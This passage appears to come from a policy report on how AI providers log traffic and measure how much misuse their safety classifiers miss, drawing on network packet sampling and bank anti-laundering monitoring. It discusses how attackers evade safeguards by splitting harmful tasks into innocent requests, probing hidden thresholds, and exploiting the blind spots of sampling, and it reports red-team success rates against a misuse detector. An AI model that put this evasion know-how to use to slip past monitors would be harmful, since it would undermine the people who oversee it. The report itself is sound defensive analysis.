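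measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If θ is one in 100 million and f is 0.1%, the measured rate is about 100,000 times the true one.

People could read the labeller's 300,000 or so alarms in about 5,000 hours and discard the false ones, which is expensive but possible for a large company. The provider would still not know r, the labeller's recall on the cases that the first classifier missed. If r is 50%, the provider needs 600 million requests for the same assurance. If the labeller misses the same cases as the first classifier, no number of requests is enough.

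Social media companies face the same problem. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company often finds too few examples of rare violations on Facebook and Instagram to estimate their frequency, so it publishes only an upper limit. Its example is a limit of 0.04% of views for terrorist propaganda, or four views in 10,000. For a provider with 100 million requests a day, the same limit would allow for up to 40,000 catastrophic requests a day.

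### Weighted sampling

A provider can find more misses with the same amount of labelling by sampling more heavily where it expects them. At Pinterest, a post's chance of entering the daily sample rises with its number of views and with the risk score from a safety model. For AI requests, which all count equally, the weight would be

wᵢ = sᵢ^γ + ε

where sᵢ is the request's risk score, γ sets how strongly the score matters, and ε is a small positive number that gives every request some chance of selection. Dividing each weight by the total gives the chance of selecting that request on each draw. The provider then uses inverse-probability weighting as before, so the extra attention to risky requests does not inflate the estimate.

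Dobi and colleagues found six to eleven times as many violations in samples weighted by score as in samples weighted by views alone. In a simulation, raising γ, which sets how strongly sampling favors high scores, from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 4 made the interval nearly three times as wide as at 1, because violations with low scores then rarely enter the sample and carry a very large weight when they do. When they made the scores less accurate, the estimates stayed right on average but became less precise.

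In the running example, the earlier calculation for a lower logging threshold assumed that about 900,000 unflagged requests a day score just under the blocking threshold, and that 70% of the misses are among them. If the provider labels half of these requests and 0.5% of the other 99 million, about 945,000 a day in total, it will find a missed request roughly every three days instead of every 100. If the misses actually score like ordinary traffic, it will find one about every 106 days, so it loses very little by trying. Banks similarly review transactions just below the threshold for an alert.

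The other 30% of the misses, which are harder to find, are among the low-scoring requests. The provider would find one of these about every 670 days and count it as 200 misses. Its monthly estimate for low-scoring requests would therefore nearly always be zero, and occasionally 200.

A provider can base the sampling weights on more than classifier scores. It can sample more from accounts it considers risky, such as those that share a payment card with a banned user, or sample more requests whose meaning is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Both methods can reveal misses that the classifier scored low. But an attacker who uses a stolen corporate account and words requests like routine office work would look safe by all of these measures, so some of the sample has to be purely random. Otherwise, whole categories of traffic where the provider doesn't expect misuse could have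 almost no chance of being selected.

OpenAI combined these approaches when it collected training data for its moderation classifier. Markov and colleagues describe three streams of prompts: a random sample, prompts the classifier scored highly, and prompts it was least certain about. This selection yielded up to 22 times as many examples of rare harms as random selection. The random sample kept part of the data representative of real use.

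To find missed campaigns, the provider should sample accounts instead of individual requests. A 1% sample of requests has less than a 2% chance of including two or more requests from a campaign of 20, and a single innocent-looking request reveals little. A 1% sample of accounts has a 1% chance of including the entire campaign, if it stays on one account.

### Re-scans of stored traffic

A provider can estimate how much its classifier misses by sampling requests, and may find the missed requests by re-scanning. Under blanket logging, it can re-scan whenever it learns something new.

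When a provider gets a better classifier, it can run it on past traffic to find what the old one missed. Suppose the new classifier finds 800 requests in last month's traffic that reviewers confirm as misuse, and the old one had flagged 760 of them. That suggests the old classifier's recall was about 95%, but the estimate is accurate only if the two classifiers make their mistakes independently. If they overlook the same things, as OpenAI's two cyber checks seem to, the true recall is lower. Either way, the other 40 requests are confirmed misses that the provider can use as training examples.

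For the rarest harms, a general re-scan would produce far too many false alarms, as the running example showed, but a specific lead makes the search much easier. If a victim names a server that attackers broke into, or a researcher publishes the exact wording of a new jailbreak, the provider can search its logs for that text and get few results. This search doesn't require a general definition of misuse, and it can find people who never triggered a classifier.

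A provider may also understand a threat only after people have started to exploit it. Requests that once looked harmless may look dangerous after someone shows how to combine the answers into a weapon. The provider can then re-scan its logs to find out who had already made such requests.

A provider can look back only as far as its retention window allows. Suppose a jailbreak starts circulating on 1 March and the provider hears about it on 1 May. A 30-day log would reach back to 1 April and cover only half of that period. Google's 55-day log for the Gemini API would reach back to 7 March.

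Any delay shrinks this further, because the log keeps expiring while engineers work. If they need three weeks to train a good classifier for the jailbreak, the 30-day log will by then reach back only to about 22 April. The provider could prevent this by pausing deletion, unless it has promised to delete logs on schedule. Anthropic's policy for Covered Models, for example, makes no exception for unflagged traffic that it might want to search later. A provider under such a rule should run a crude search on the first day and keep what it finds. The better classifier can later remove the false alarms, but it can't recover anything that the crude search missed and the provider has since deleted.

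### Tests that need no user data

A provider that keeps no unflagged traffic can still test its classifier with harmful requests that it wrote itself or that red-teamers sent. It knows how many there were, so it can measure recall directly. With 1,000 test requests and a recall of 90%, the margin of error is about two percentage points, which is far more precise than any estimate it could get for rare harms from 100 million real requests. Akpinar and colleagues recommend synthetic and public data as a way to test detectors without routinely reading users' conversations.

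The provider can also send test requests through the live system every day to check whether the classifier is running at all. If Anthropic had done this with its contractors' traffic, it would probably have noticed within days that its biological-weapons filters were off, instead of after eleven months.

But the margin of error applies only to the kinds of requests in the test. True recall is an average of the recall for each kind of misuse, weighted by how common each kind is:

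R = a₁R₁ + a₂R₂ + …

where aⱼ is the share of misuse of kind j and Rⱼ is the classifier's recall for it. Tests can measure Rⱼ for the kinds that somebody has thought of. They can't supply the shares, and they leave out the kinds that nobody has anticipated. If a classifier catches 95% of familiar misuse and 10% of an unfamiliar kind that makes up 30% of the total, its true recall is about 70%, while the tests will report 95%.

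The best direct comparison of synthetic and deployment sessions comes from the model developer Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reads a model's internal activity and tested it on both kinds of session. When set to flag no more than 1% of the harmless sessions in its tuning data, the detector caught 92.1% of the harmful synthetic sessions and 72.7% of the harmful deployment sessions. A provider that had tested it only on synthetic sessions would have expected it to miss about 8% of harmful sessions in deployment, when it actually missed about 27%.

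Unfamiliarity with deployment sessions can't explain the gap, because the training data included more of them than synthetic ones. At a looser setting the gap narrowed to 97.8% against 92.5%, but the detector then flagged 6.9% of the harmless deployment sessions, up from 1.3%. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because an AI model decided which sessions were harmful. The deployment sessions are also very unlikely to be a random sample of ordinary use, since nearly half of them were judged harmful.

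Synthetic data also reflects what its creators chose to include. Akpinar and colleagues excluded role-play requests from their synthetic training data. When they later examined real conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, an AI judge flagged 26.7% of the chatbot's replies for claiming a physical body, often because of stage directions in role-play. The detectors trained on this data flagged far fewer. It isn't clear which was right, since the judge may have counted fiction as literal claims, but a test drawn from the same synthetic data could not have revealed the disagreement.

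Red-teamers can find more than a fixed test can because they adapt, but how much they find depends on their method. One automated attacker got the Reflection model to help with 84 of 100 harmful cyber tasks, while an older one succeeded on 54 with the same number of tries. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks by an outside red-teaming system. Their detector reduced the share of attacks that succeeded without a flag from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had never received feedback from it. Someone who could see which requests it blocked would presumably evade it more often. Pramod and colleagues likewise expect benchmark results to overstate real safety, because actual attackers can always try something new.

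Synthetic tests are most useful for checking whether a classifier catches known threats, and they need updating as new threats are discovered. Once a provider has found a new technique in its logs, it can write its own examples, add them to the test and delete the original conversations. A provider with only a selective log has to learn about new techniques mainly from red-teamers, other companies and victims.

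## What has network security learned from sampling and full capture?

A busy network link carries more data than most organisations can store for long, so network operators have to choose what to record. They have faced this choice for far longer than AI providers have. Computers send data in small units called packets. Each packet has a header, which gives the sender's and recipient's addresses, and a payload, which holds the content. A flow is the set of packets belonging to one connection, such as a single download.

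Under packet sampling, a router keeps each packet with a small probability, for example 1 in 100, regardless of which connection it belongs to. Under flow sampling, it groups packets into flows and then keeps or drops each flow whole. For an AI provider, the equivalents would be keeping random requests and keeping random conversations. Packet sampling uses much less of the router's resources, because flow sampling requires the router to match every packet to a connection before it can discard anything.

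### What sampling hides

In *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?* (2006), Mai, Chuah and colleagues ran standard attack detectors on full and sampled versions of the same traffic. The data were packet headers from three links in a large internet provider's network. Besides packet and flow sampling, they tested two methods that favour large flows. Smart sampling is more likely to keep larger flows. Sample-and-hold picks packets at random and then keeps every later packet from the same flow.

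One detector looked for surges in the number of new connections, which can signal an attack meant to overwhelm a target. In 17 hours of complete traffic, it found 21 surges. The table shows how many it still found after sampling. The rates in the first column are for packet sampling, and Mai and colleagues set the other methods to keep about the same number of flows.

| Rate | Share of flows kept | Packet sampling | Flow sampling | Smart sampling | Sample-and-hold |
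|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 36.7% | 19 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.0% | 6 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1 | 13 | 1 | 1 |

None of the methods produced a false surge. The 21 surges are those the detector found in the full data, and they were not confirmed as attacks. The experiment therefore measures what sampling loses, not how good the detector was.

Even flow sampling loses surges, because it adds noise. Let λ be the average number of new connections per second, σ² the variance of that number and p the share of flows kept. If sampling merely scaled the counts down, their variance would be p²σ². But it removes flows at random, so the variance is approximately

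p²σ² + λp(1 − p)

Suppose a link has an average of 1,000 new connections a second, with a standard deviation of 100. In a 1% sample, real changes in traffic contribute 1 to the variance of the count and sampling contributes 9.9, so about nine tenths of the variance is sampling noise. In the trace that Mai and colleagues used, sampling noise accounted for almost 80% of the variance at the 1-in-1,000 rate. This noise makes a real surge much harder to distinguish from chance.

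Sampling can also create false alarms. In a port scan, an attacker tries many addresses or entry points to find one that responds. One of the detectors recognises scans by their failed connections, and it treats any flow with only a single opening packet as a failure. If packet sampling picks only the opening packet of a long, harmless connection, the detector counts that connection as failed. Packet sampling at 1 in 10 roughly tripled this detector's false positives. At 1 in 500, the share of scanners it found had dropped from 79.6% to 45.6%.

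Something similar could happen with prompts. A request to get past a server's password looks suspicious on its own, but less so after ten messages about the user's own broken machine. A provider that samples individual requests may therefore overestimate misuse as well as miss it, which is another reason to sample whole conversations or accounts.

In the port-scan experiment, 1-in-100 packet sampling found more of the scanners than smart sampling or sample-and-hold did, though it kept far fewer packets. At the matched settings, smart sampling kept 63% of all packets and sample-and-hold kept about half. Both of those methods are biased against small flows, and most scanning connections consist of one packet. An AI provider that kept its longest sessions in full could likewise store most of its text and still lose the short exchanges in which a misuser got what they needed.

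These detectors used only headers. According to *Characterizing and Improving Distributed Intrusion Detection Systems*, Snort, a widely used tool that compares traffic with known attack patterns, performed considerably worse even when it received one packet in five.

### Measures that survive sampling

Some events remain visible in a very small sample if the monitor measures the right thing. In the Software Engineering Institute's *FloCon 2006 Proceedings*, Brauckhoff, Tellenbach and colleagues showed this for the Blaster worm, which spread across the internet in August 2003. They reconstructed packets from a week of connection records from the Swiss academic network, because data-protection law and limited storage made real packet traces of that length hard to obtain. They sampled the packets at rates from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. To create a baseline, they removed the worm's packets, and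 they measured how far the infected traffic departed from it.

They compared three measures:

- **The number of packets** survived sampling almost perfectly, since anyone can multiply the sampled count by 10 or 1,000. But Blaster accounted for less than 1% of packets, so this measure barely showed the worm even in the full data.
- **The number of flows** showed the worm clearly in the full data, but the signal shrank drastically under sampling.
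- **The entropy of destination addresses** showed the worm clearly in the full data and almost as clearly at 1 in 1,000.

Entropy measures how evenly traffic is spread. If pᵢ is the share of traffic going to address i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy, H, is 0 when all traffic goes to one address and 10 when it is spread evenly over 1,024 addresses. The Blaster worm raised the entropy by contacting large numbers of addresses in search of machines to infect. A random sample has far fewer packets, but they are still spread widely. The signal also weakened only slowly when Brauckhoff and colleagues deleted up to 90% of the worm's packets before sampling.

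This is a favourable case, because Blaster was one very large event and a real detector would have to estimate the baseline without knowing which packets to remove. At the same workshop, Zseby argued that network engineers were too sceptical of sampling and should "trust the power of statistics", but she also listed stealthy attacks and slow port scans among the things sampling handles badly.

The same division should hold for AI traffic. Alibaba's distillation campaign against Anthropic involved 151 million exchanges over about three months, so a random sample of one request in 1,000 would have included roughly 1,600 of them a day. A monitor could hardly miss the campaign, because so many of those exchanges would repeat the same instruction. The same sample would have about a 2% chance of including any request from a campaign of 20. A provider could therefore use a small random log to watch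 for mass misuse such as distillation, spam and romance scams, but not for a single person working towards a weapon.

### Recording the start of every connection

*Building a Time Machine* (Kornexl, Paxson and colleagues, 2005) describes a recorder that saves the first 20 kilobytes of each connection, including the content, and drops the rest. This saves storage because most connections are short and a few very large ones carry most of the data. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, only 12% of connections were larger than 20 kilobytes, but they accounted for 96% of the bytes.

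The laboratory's traffic averaged 1.5 terabytes a day. Its existing recorder used a fixed list of 85 filter terms to skip whole categories, including all web traffic, and kept about 4% of the total. The Time Machine discarded 98% on average. With 90 gigabytes of disk space, it kept data on all connections that used TCP, the protocol behind most web, email and file traffic, for three to five days. In a simulation for the same site, four days of traffic fit in 68 gigabytes with the cutoff, while recording everything filled 64 gigabytes in three hours.

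The savings depended on the mix of traffic. A university network in Munich with more web use discarded about 85%. Cutting the limit from 20 to 10 kilobytes saved only about another 30%, because most of the large transfers were already gone.

The Time Machine soon proved useful when laboratory staff began investigating a suspicious web request three days after it happened. The old filter had skipped the server's reply, but the Time Machine had kept it. The reply confirmed that the attacker had got in, and the rest of the record showed what else the attacker had done. The Time Machine's log was more useful than the filter's, though about half the size, because nobody had to guess beforehand which kinds of traffic would matter.

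An AI provider could use this idea but should not copy the cutoff directly. The beginning of a network connection usually reveals its purpose, whereas a person who splits a harmful task into innocent steps may reveal the purpose only at the end. It would make more sense to keep everything users write and trim bulky material, such as long documents they paste in. Trimming could still lose evidence, because attackers sometimes hide instructions for an AI agent inside a document or email.

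Removing repetition is safer because it loses nothing. Many applications resend the whole conversation with every new message, so a raw log of a 100-message session would contain 5,050 messages (1 + 2 + … + 100). Storing each message once would make the log about 50 times smaller.

### Deciding early or late

Software engineers face a related choice when they trace a request through the many programs that make up a large website. In head sampling, the system decides at the start whether to record a request, usually at random, and passes that decision to every program involved. In tail sampling, all the programs send records of what they did to a collector, which holds them until the request is finished. The collector can then keep the records of requests that failed or took too long.

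Suppose a website handles a million requests and 100 of them fail:

| Rule | Requests recorded | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| Head sampling, 1% at random | 10,000 | 1 on average |
| Tail sampling, all failures and 1% of the rest | about 10,100 | 100 |

The permanent logs are almost the same size, but tail sampling requires the system to collect and briefly hold all million requests. It also works this well only because a failed request produces an error message. Misuse of an AI model often looks like an ordinary successful request, so a provider that waits until a request finishes to decide whether to keep its log is still limited by how well its classifier detects misuse.

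The classifier has more information if the provider waits for the model's answer before deciding what to store. By OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5.6, a provider that waited would lose less than half as many biology cases as one that decided on the prompt alone. In cybersecurity, the reduction would be only about a quarter.

A provider can also wait for the end of the conversation. If the provider in the running example held each request for an hour, it would buffer about 4.2 million requests at a time, compared with 3 billion for a 30-day log. But an hour is too short for a campaign that lasts weeks. Kornexl and colleagues had the same objection to intrusion detectors that hold the start of each connection for a few seconds and save it only if there is an alert. When a computer turns out to be compromised, investigators want to know what it did before the alert, but those systems have already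 deleted the earlier traffic.

*Enriching Network Security Analysis with Time Travel* describes a later version of the Time Machine that combined a long buffer with a detector. The detector can make the recorder store suspicious activity permanently, and it can retrieve earlier traffic to analyse again. Under a similar default rule for business customers, Anthropic keeps everything for up to 30 days and flagged content for up to two years. From this perspective, selective and blanket logging differ mainly in how long the provider waits before it deletes what looks harmless.

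### The 2023 theft of US government email

In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 read email that 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals stored in Microsoft's cloud. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examines major cyber incidents, reports in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group was believed to have links to the Chinese government. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so Microsoft's systems treated the intruders as legitimate users.

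The State Department discovered the theft through MailItemsAccessed, a log that tracks access to mailboxes. Its security team had written a custom alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for this log. On 16 June the rule produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and called Microsoft the same day. By then the intruders had been inside some mailboxes for weeks, and they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

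The department had the log only because it paid for a premium licence. Customers on cheaper plans could not see it, so they could not have written such a rule. The log also recorded all routine events. A log of only suspicious logins might have been empty, since the forged tokens passed Microsoft's checks.

The log did not need to contain the emails themselves, which supports keeping metadata on all activity and content on much less of it. The case is less clear on whether the provider or the customer should hold the record, because a customer noticed the theft but only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims.

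Microsoft's records were also limited, because the standard retention period for the logs was 30 days. The company dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it might have begun earlier. An investigator who finds intruders in the earliest entries of a 30-day log in mid-June can't tell whether they were already there before the log began.

The theft of the key was even harder to reconstruct. Microsoft suspected it was connected to an intrusion into its network between April and August 2021. The company drew up 46 hypotheses, but nine months after discovering the email theft, it still did not know how or when the group got the key.

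In July 2023, Microsoft announced that customers on its standard plan would get detailed logs of email access at no extra charge, and that it would keep their audit logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. The Cyber Safety Review Board later recommended that all cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logging at no extra charge. Microsoft also began a wider programme of security improvements, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), who served on the board, describes the programme in *Cyber Safety Review Board* as part of Microsoft's strategic response.

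### Thirty days against the length of an intrusion

In August 2021, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told US federal agencies to keep most kinds of log for much longer than 30 days. Its memorandum M-21-31 required 12 months in storage that agencies could search quickly, then another 18 months in slower, cheaper storage. It required only 72 hours for full packet captures, which include content.

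Thirty months of logs is long enough to matter in a case like the stolen key. In June 2023, logs kept that long would have gone back to December 2020, before the intrusion that Microsoft suspected. But the memorandum applied to agencies, not to Microsoft's internal systems, and a longer record would have helped only if the relevant events had been logged.

Whether 30 days of logs is enough depends on how long intruders go unnoticed, which security companies call dwell time. *M-Trends 2025*, a report by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, gives a median of 11 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 26 when an outsider, such as the police, reported it to them. If investigators open a 30-day log on day 11, it covers the whole of a typical intrusion and the 19 days before it. On day 26, the median for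 cases that outsiders reported, the log covers only four days before the intrusion, and many of the intrusions in that group will have begun before the log does.

Espionage intrusions can last far longer. In September 2025, Google described a campaign using a backdoor called Brickstorm, in which the intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. A 30-day log would cover less than a tenth of that. Reported dwell times leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true ones are probably longer.

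An AI provider also needs logs from before the break-in. Dwell time starts when the attacker gets in, but the attacker may have used a model earlier to choose targets and write tools. If the attacker prepares for three weeks and the victim notices 11 days after the break-in, the earliest requests are 32 days old, and a provider that keeps logs for 30 days will have deleted them. The provider may hear about the attack even later if the victim doesn't know that a model was involved.

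By these figures, a 30-day window is more useful against fast criminal attacks than against slow espionage. To look further back, a provider could follow the federal memorandum's approach, keeping account records and classifier scores for a year or more and full text for a shorter time.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Prompts usually reveal more about a person than network records do. Mai and colleagues worked with traces that held only the first 64 bytes of each packet, which is enough to show that one address contacted another but seldom what anyone wrote. *Traffic Monitoring Considered Reasonable* points out that researchers have to work to turn such data into an account of what a particular person did online yesterday. It adds that traces from the core of a large network are generally less sensitive than traces from a single university department. Prompt logs need no such reconstruction,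 because users describe their illnesses, legal troubles and business plans in their own words, under their own accounts.

The contrast is weaker for the Time Machine, which did store content. But encryption now hides most of what a network recorder would capture, whereas an AI provider normally has to process prompts in readable form to answer them. Evidence that full capture was acceptable on a laboratory's network in 2005 is therefore little help in judging whether it is acceptable for prompts.

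Storage is a much smaller problem for AI providers than it was for network engineers, who turned to sampling because they had no room for the data. At 10 kilobytes each, the 100 million daily requests in the running example come to one terabyte. The Berkeley laboratory's network, which served about 9,000 computers, carried more than that in a day in 2005. Long agent sessions would increase the volume, but the break-even calculation showed that even a hundredfold increase would cost little compared with the other consequences of keeping the text. A provider that samples or discards its text traffic therefore needs a different justification from the one network operators had.

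## What has banking learned from monitoring transactions?

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering (disguising where criminal money came from), requires banks to keep a broad range of records. Banks must keep most of them for at least five years, according to FFIEC's *Appendix P*, part of the manual for federal bank examiners. That is about 60 times the 30 days common among AI providers. The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of records and retention period*, also requires banks to store the records so that they can retrieve them within a reasonable time.

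Nobody reads most of these records. Software checks transactions against a set of rules, which banks call scenarios. A rule might cover accounts that receive a large sum and send it on within days. When transactions match a rule, the software raises an alert. An analyst then decides whether to dismiss it, investigate further or send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. These rules serve the same purpose as an AI provider's first-stage classifier, except that they determine only what people review, and transactions that raise no alert stay on file.

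FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), issued against TD Bank, sets out two reporting duties. A bank must report every cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days, whether or not it looks suspicious. It must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts that make them suspicious.

### Structuring

Someone with $45,000 in cash can avoid the cash report by depositing $9,000 on each of five days, because banks only have to add up cash from the same day. Splitting transactions to stay below a known threshold is called structuring. Congress made it a crime in 1986, after some courts had held that customers who split their deposits broke no law. The threshold is public, so without the offence anyone could have avoided the report by making a few extra deposits. The offence applies wherever the money came from, so prosecutors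 can charge someone for the splitting without proving an underlying crime.

Banks must also treat a transaction as suspicious if its purpose is to evade a reporting requirement. A customer who splits cash into small deposits to avoid the cash report may therefore trigger a suspicious activity report instead. But the bank can recognise the pattern only if it has kept records of the small deposits. If it stored only transactions above $10,000, it would have none of them. A selective log can miss a misuse campaign split across requests in the same way.

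An AI provider could copy this approach by prohibiting users from splitting a forbidden task to get it past the safeguards. It could then ban an account for the evasion without establishing how the person meant to use the answers. It would still have to judge whether the person meant to evade the safeguards. A shop that takes in $9,000 of cash a day looks like a structurer, and programmers routinely break large jobs into small requests. Unlike the banks' reporting threshold, an AI provider's threshold is not public, but attackers can find it by trial and error.

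### Pressure to raise the thresholds

The $10,000 threshold dates from 1970, when that sum was worth more than $80,000 in today's money. Inflation has steadily brought more ordinary transactions within the rule without anyone choosing to widen it.

Several attempts to change this were under way in 2025 and 2026. According to BillTrack50, a House bill, as introduced in March 2025, would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and the main threshold for suspicious activity from $5,000 to $10,000. U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1799* (2026) is the amended version that reached the full House on 19 March 2026. A Senate bill described in McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025) would also adjust the cash threshold for inflation every five years.

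FinCEN proposed a broad reform of banks' anti-laundering programmes on 7 April 2026 (BDO, 2026) but left the thresholds unchanged. In a June letter, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) said it was "deeply disappointed" by that omission. FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July that the Treasury might still raise the thresholds, according to *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026). In September the Treasury was still considering an increase.

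Proposals to lower thresholds have met resistance. In 2025, FinCEN ordered money-transfer businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash-backed transfers of $200 or more. Six months later it extended the order to entire counties but raised the minimum to $1,000 to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, as *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold* reports. In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a plan to lower the recordkeeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

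### How many alerts lead to a report

Public figures on alerts are scarce, partly because the law forbids banks to tell customers about suspicious activity reports. The best-known figures come from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, which surveyed 19 institutions. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. If every report had started with an alert, 4% of alerts would have led to one. The true share is probably lower, since some reports start with a tip from branch staff or the police.

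Among the banks that kept count, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Together, the two figures suggest that roughly one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The institute wanted lighter rules, so it had an interest in making the system look wasteful. The estimate also leaves out cases in which investigators found a report in FinCEN's database and used it without contacting the bank.

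The 4% of alerts that become reports measures how often analysts also found the flagged activity suspicious. It is not precision in the sense used for AI classifiers, because a report is not a finding of crime. Banks file some reports because they are unsure where a customer got the money, according to Anthony (2026), who testified to Congress for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

A bank can also raise the share of alerts that become reports by missing more crime. If it sets its thresholds so high that only blatant cases trigger an alert, most alerts will lead to a report. FinCEN found that TD Bank's early adjustments to its rules focused on this share and on reducing false positives. In 2017, reviewers told the bank to pay attention to capturing true positives as well.

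### Testing just below the threshold

Banks can look for missed cases by reviewing transactions that almost triggered an alert. In an invented example, a rule raises an alert on any account that takes in at least $50,000 of cash in a month. The bank draws random samples of accounts from two bands just below that threshold, and analysts review them as if they had raised alerts.

| Cash received in the month | Accounts | Reviewed | Worth reporting | Estimated total worth reporting |
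|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 or more | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 |
| $40,000 to $50,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 200 |
| $30,000 to $40,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 100 |

Suppose the bank has decided in advance to lower the line wherever at least 3% of sampled accounts deserve a report. It would then lower the line to $40,000. Of the roughly 400 suspicious accounts above $30,000, the old rule caught 100 and the new one would catch about 300.

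The bank would have to review 4,000 more alerts a month. At half an hour each, that would take about a dozen more analysts, and the share of alerts worth reporting would fall from 10% to 6%. Before hiring them, the bank should probably enlarge the sample. With 10 suspicious accounts among 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 9%, so the true rate could still be below the bank's 3% standard.

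Starting in April 2004, U.S. Bank set its software to produce a fixed number of certain alerts each month, whatever the level of risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018). It based the limits on how many staff it had, and at one point it employed only 32 investigators while holding more than $340 billion in assets. The bank tested the limits by having staff investigate samples of alerts that fell outside them. Staff regularly found that more than 25% of these should have led to suspicious activity reports, according to the Department of Justice's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against US Bancorp*. The bank lacked the staff to investigate more alerts, so it ended the tests and left the thresholds where they were.

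That 25% is about six times the average yield of alerts in the Bank Policy Institute's survey. The comparison is loose, since the banks and methods differ, but it suggests that U.S. Bank was ignoring better leads than many banks were pursuing. Prosecutors later estimated that proper monitoring over six months would have produced 2,121 more reports, according to American Banker's *Regulators fine U.S. Bank more than $600M for AML errors*.

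TD Bank's managers knew about this case. In 2018, the executive who later ran its US anti-money-laundering programme told an oversight committee that TD analysed activity below each threshold and would consider lowering a threshold if it found enough missed cases. By then, the bank had effectively stopped this analysis. From 2018 to 2022, it tested only one of its roughly 40 rules, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which TD Bank admitted in a plea agreement.

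An AI provider can run the same test on its classifier only if it stores requests that score just below the flagging threshold. It would still need a random sample of requests to find misuse that the classifier scores as ordinary.

### The TD Bank case

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to a conspiracy that included money laundering. FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty and credited part of it for the bank's payments to other agencies. The table shows how much the bank's automated monitoring left out between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024. The figures for monitored transactions and the averages are calculated from the totals and percentages the bank admitted.

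| | Transactions | Value | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | about 1.3 billion (8%) | about $6.4 trillion (26%) | about $5,100 |
| Not monitored | 14.6 billion (92%) | $18.3 trillion (74%) | about $1,250 |

The gap had existed since about 2011. The software skipped most cheques, transfers between accounts at the bank, and all domestic payments through the ACH network, which carries wages and automatic bill payments. Many of these transactions were low-risk, but the bank never systematically reviewed whether it should leave them out. In 2012, 2019 and 2020, managers turned down employees' proposals to monitor ACH payments.

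Some of the rules TD did run could hardly have worked. In 2020, the bank added Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, to two rules written for wire transfers. These rules raised alerts when a personal account received at least $10,000 or sent at least $9,000 within five days. Zelle customers could transfer no more than $10,000 in any 30 days, so their payments would almost never trigger either rule. The bank nevertheless told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle.

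In about 2011, TD also switched off its rules for large cash deposits by businesses. It intended to recalibrate them and switch them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. During that time, one laundering group deposited more than $122 million in cash into a single account without triggering an automated alert.

Bank staff sometimes noticed the crime without software. A man staff knew as David, whose network moved about $474 million through TD, carried large amounts of cash into branches and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. One employee asked how his network's transactions were not money laundering, and a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Some branches did report him internally, but the team that received their warnings was understaffed and told several branches to stop sending new ones about certain customers, including his network. Monthly reports also singled out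 the network's huge purchases of bank cheques, but they went to one executive, who did not read them carefully.

TD had records of the transactions but did not scan most of them, and its staff did not act on much of what they saw. Selective logging risks almost the opposite failure, in which the relevant records were never kept. An AI provider with a blanket log could repeat TD's mistake if it stored every prompt but ran no monitor on them.

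### What a later review can recover

Because TD had kept its transaction records, investigators could work out what the switched-off cash rule would have caught. The rule would have raised about 161 alerts on the account with $122 million in deposits and another 271 on business accounts controlled by David's network. This was a re-scan with an old rule instead of a new classifier.

FinCEN also required a much larger re-scan, which banks call a lookback. An independent consultant must examine transactions from 2018 until TD has fully introduced its new monitoring system. The review includes Zelle payments, transactions involving high-risk countries, and activity that raised no alert because of the gaps. The final report is due by April 2027. TD then has 90 days to file the reports it should have filed at the time, with one automatic 60-day extension.

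A Ponzi scheme that used TD accounts shows what such a review can achieve. Between 2018 and 2023, the bank processed more than 3,000 transactions for it, worth over $300 million. After an inquiry from law enforcement in 2021, TD began filing reports, but they covered only about 1% of the suspicious activity. In 2024, it filed a report that covered about 98%. TD still had records of nearly the whole scheme, but by then the scheme was more than six years old and investors had lost their money.

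Five years of records would not have been enough for the lookback. When FinCEN issued its order, a bank that deleted each record after five years would have had nothing from before October 2019, so it would have been missing the first 21 months of the review period.

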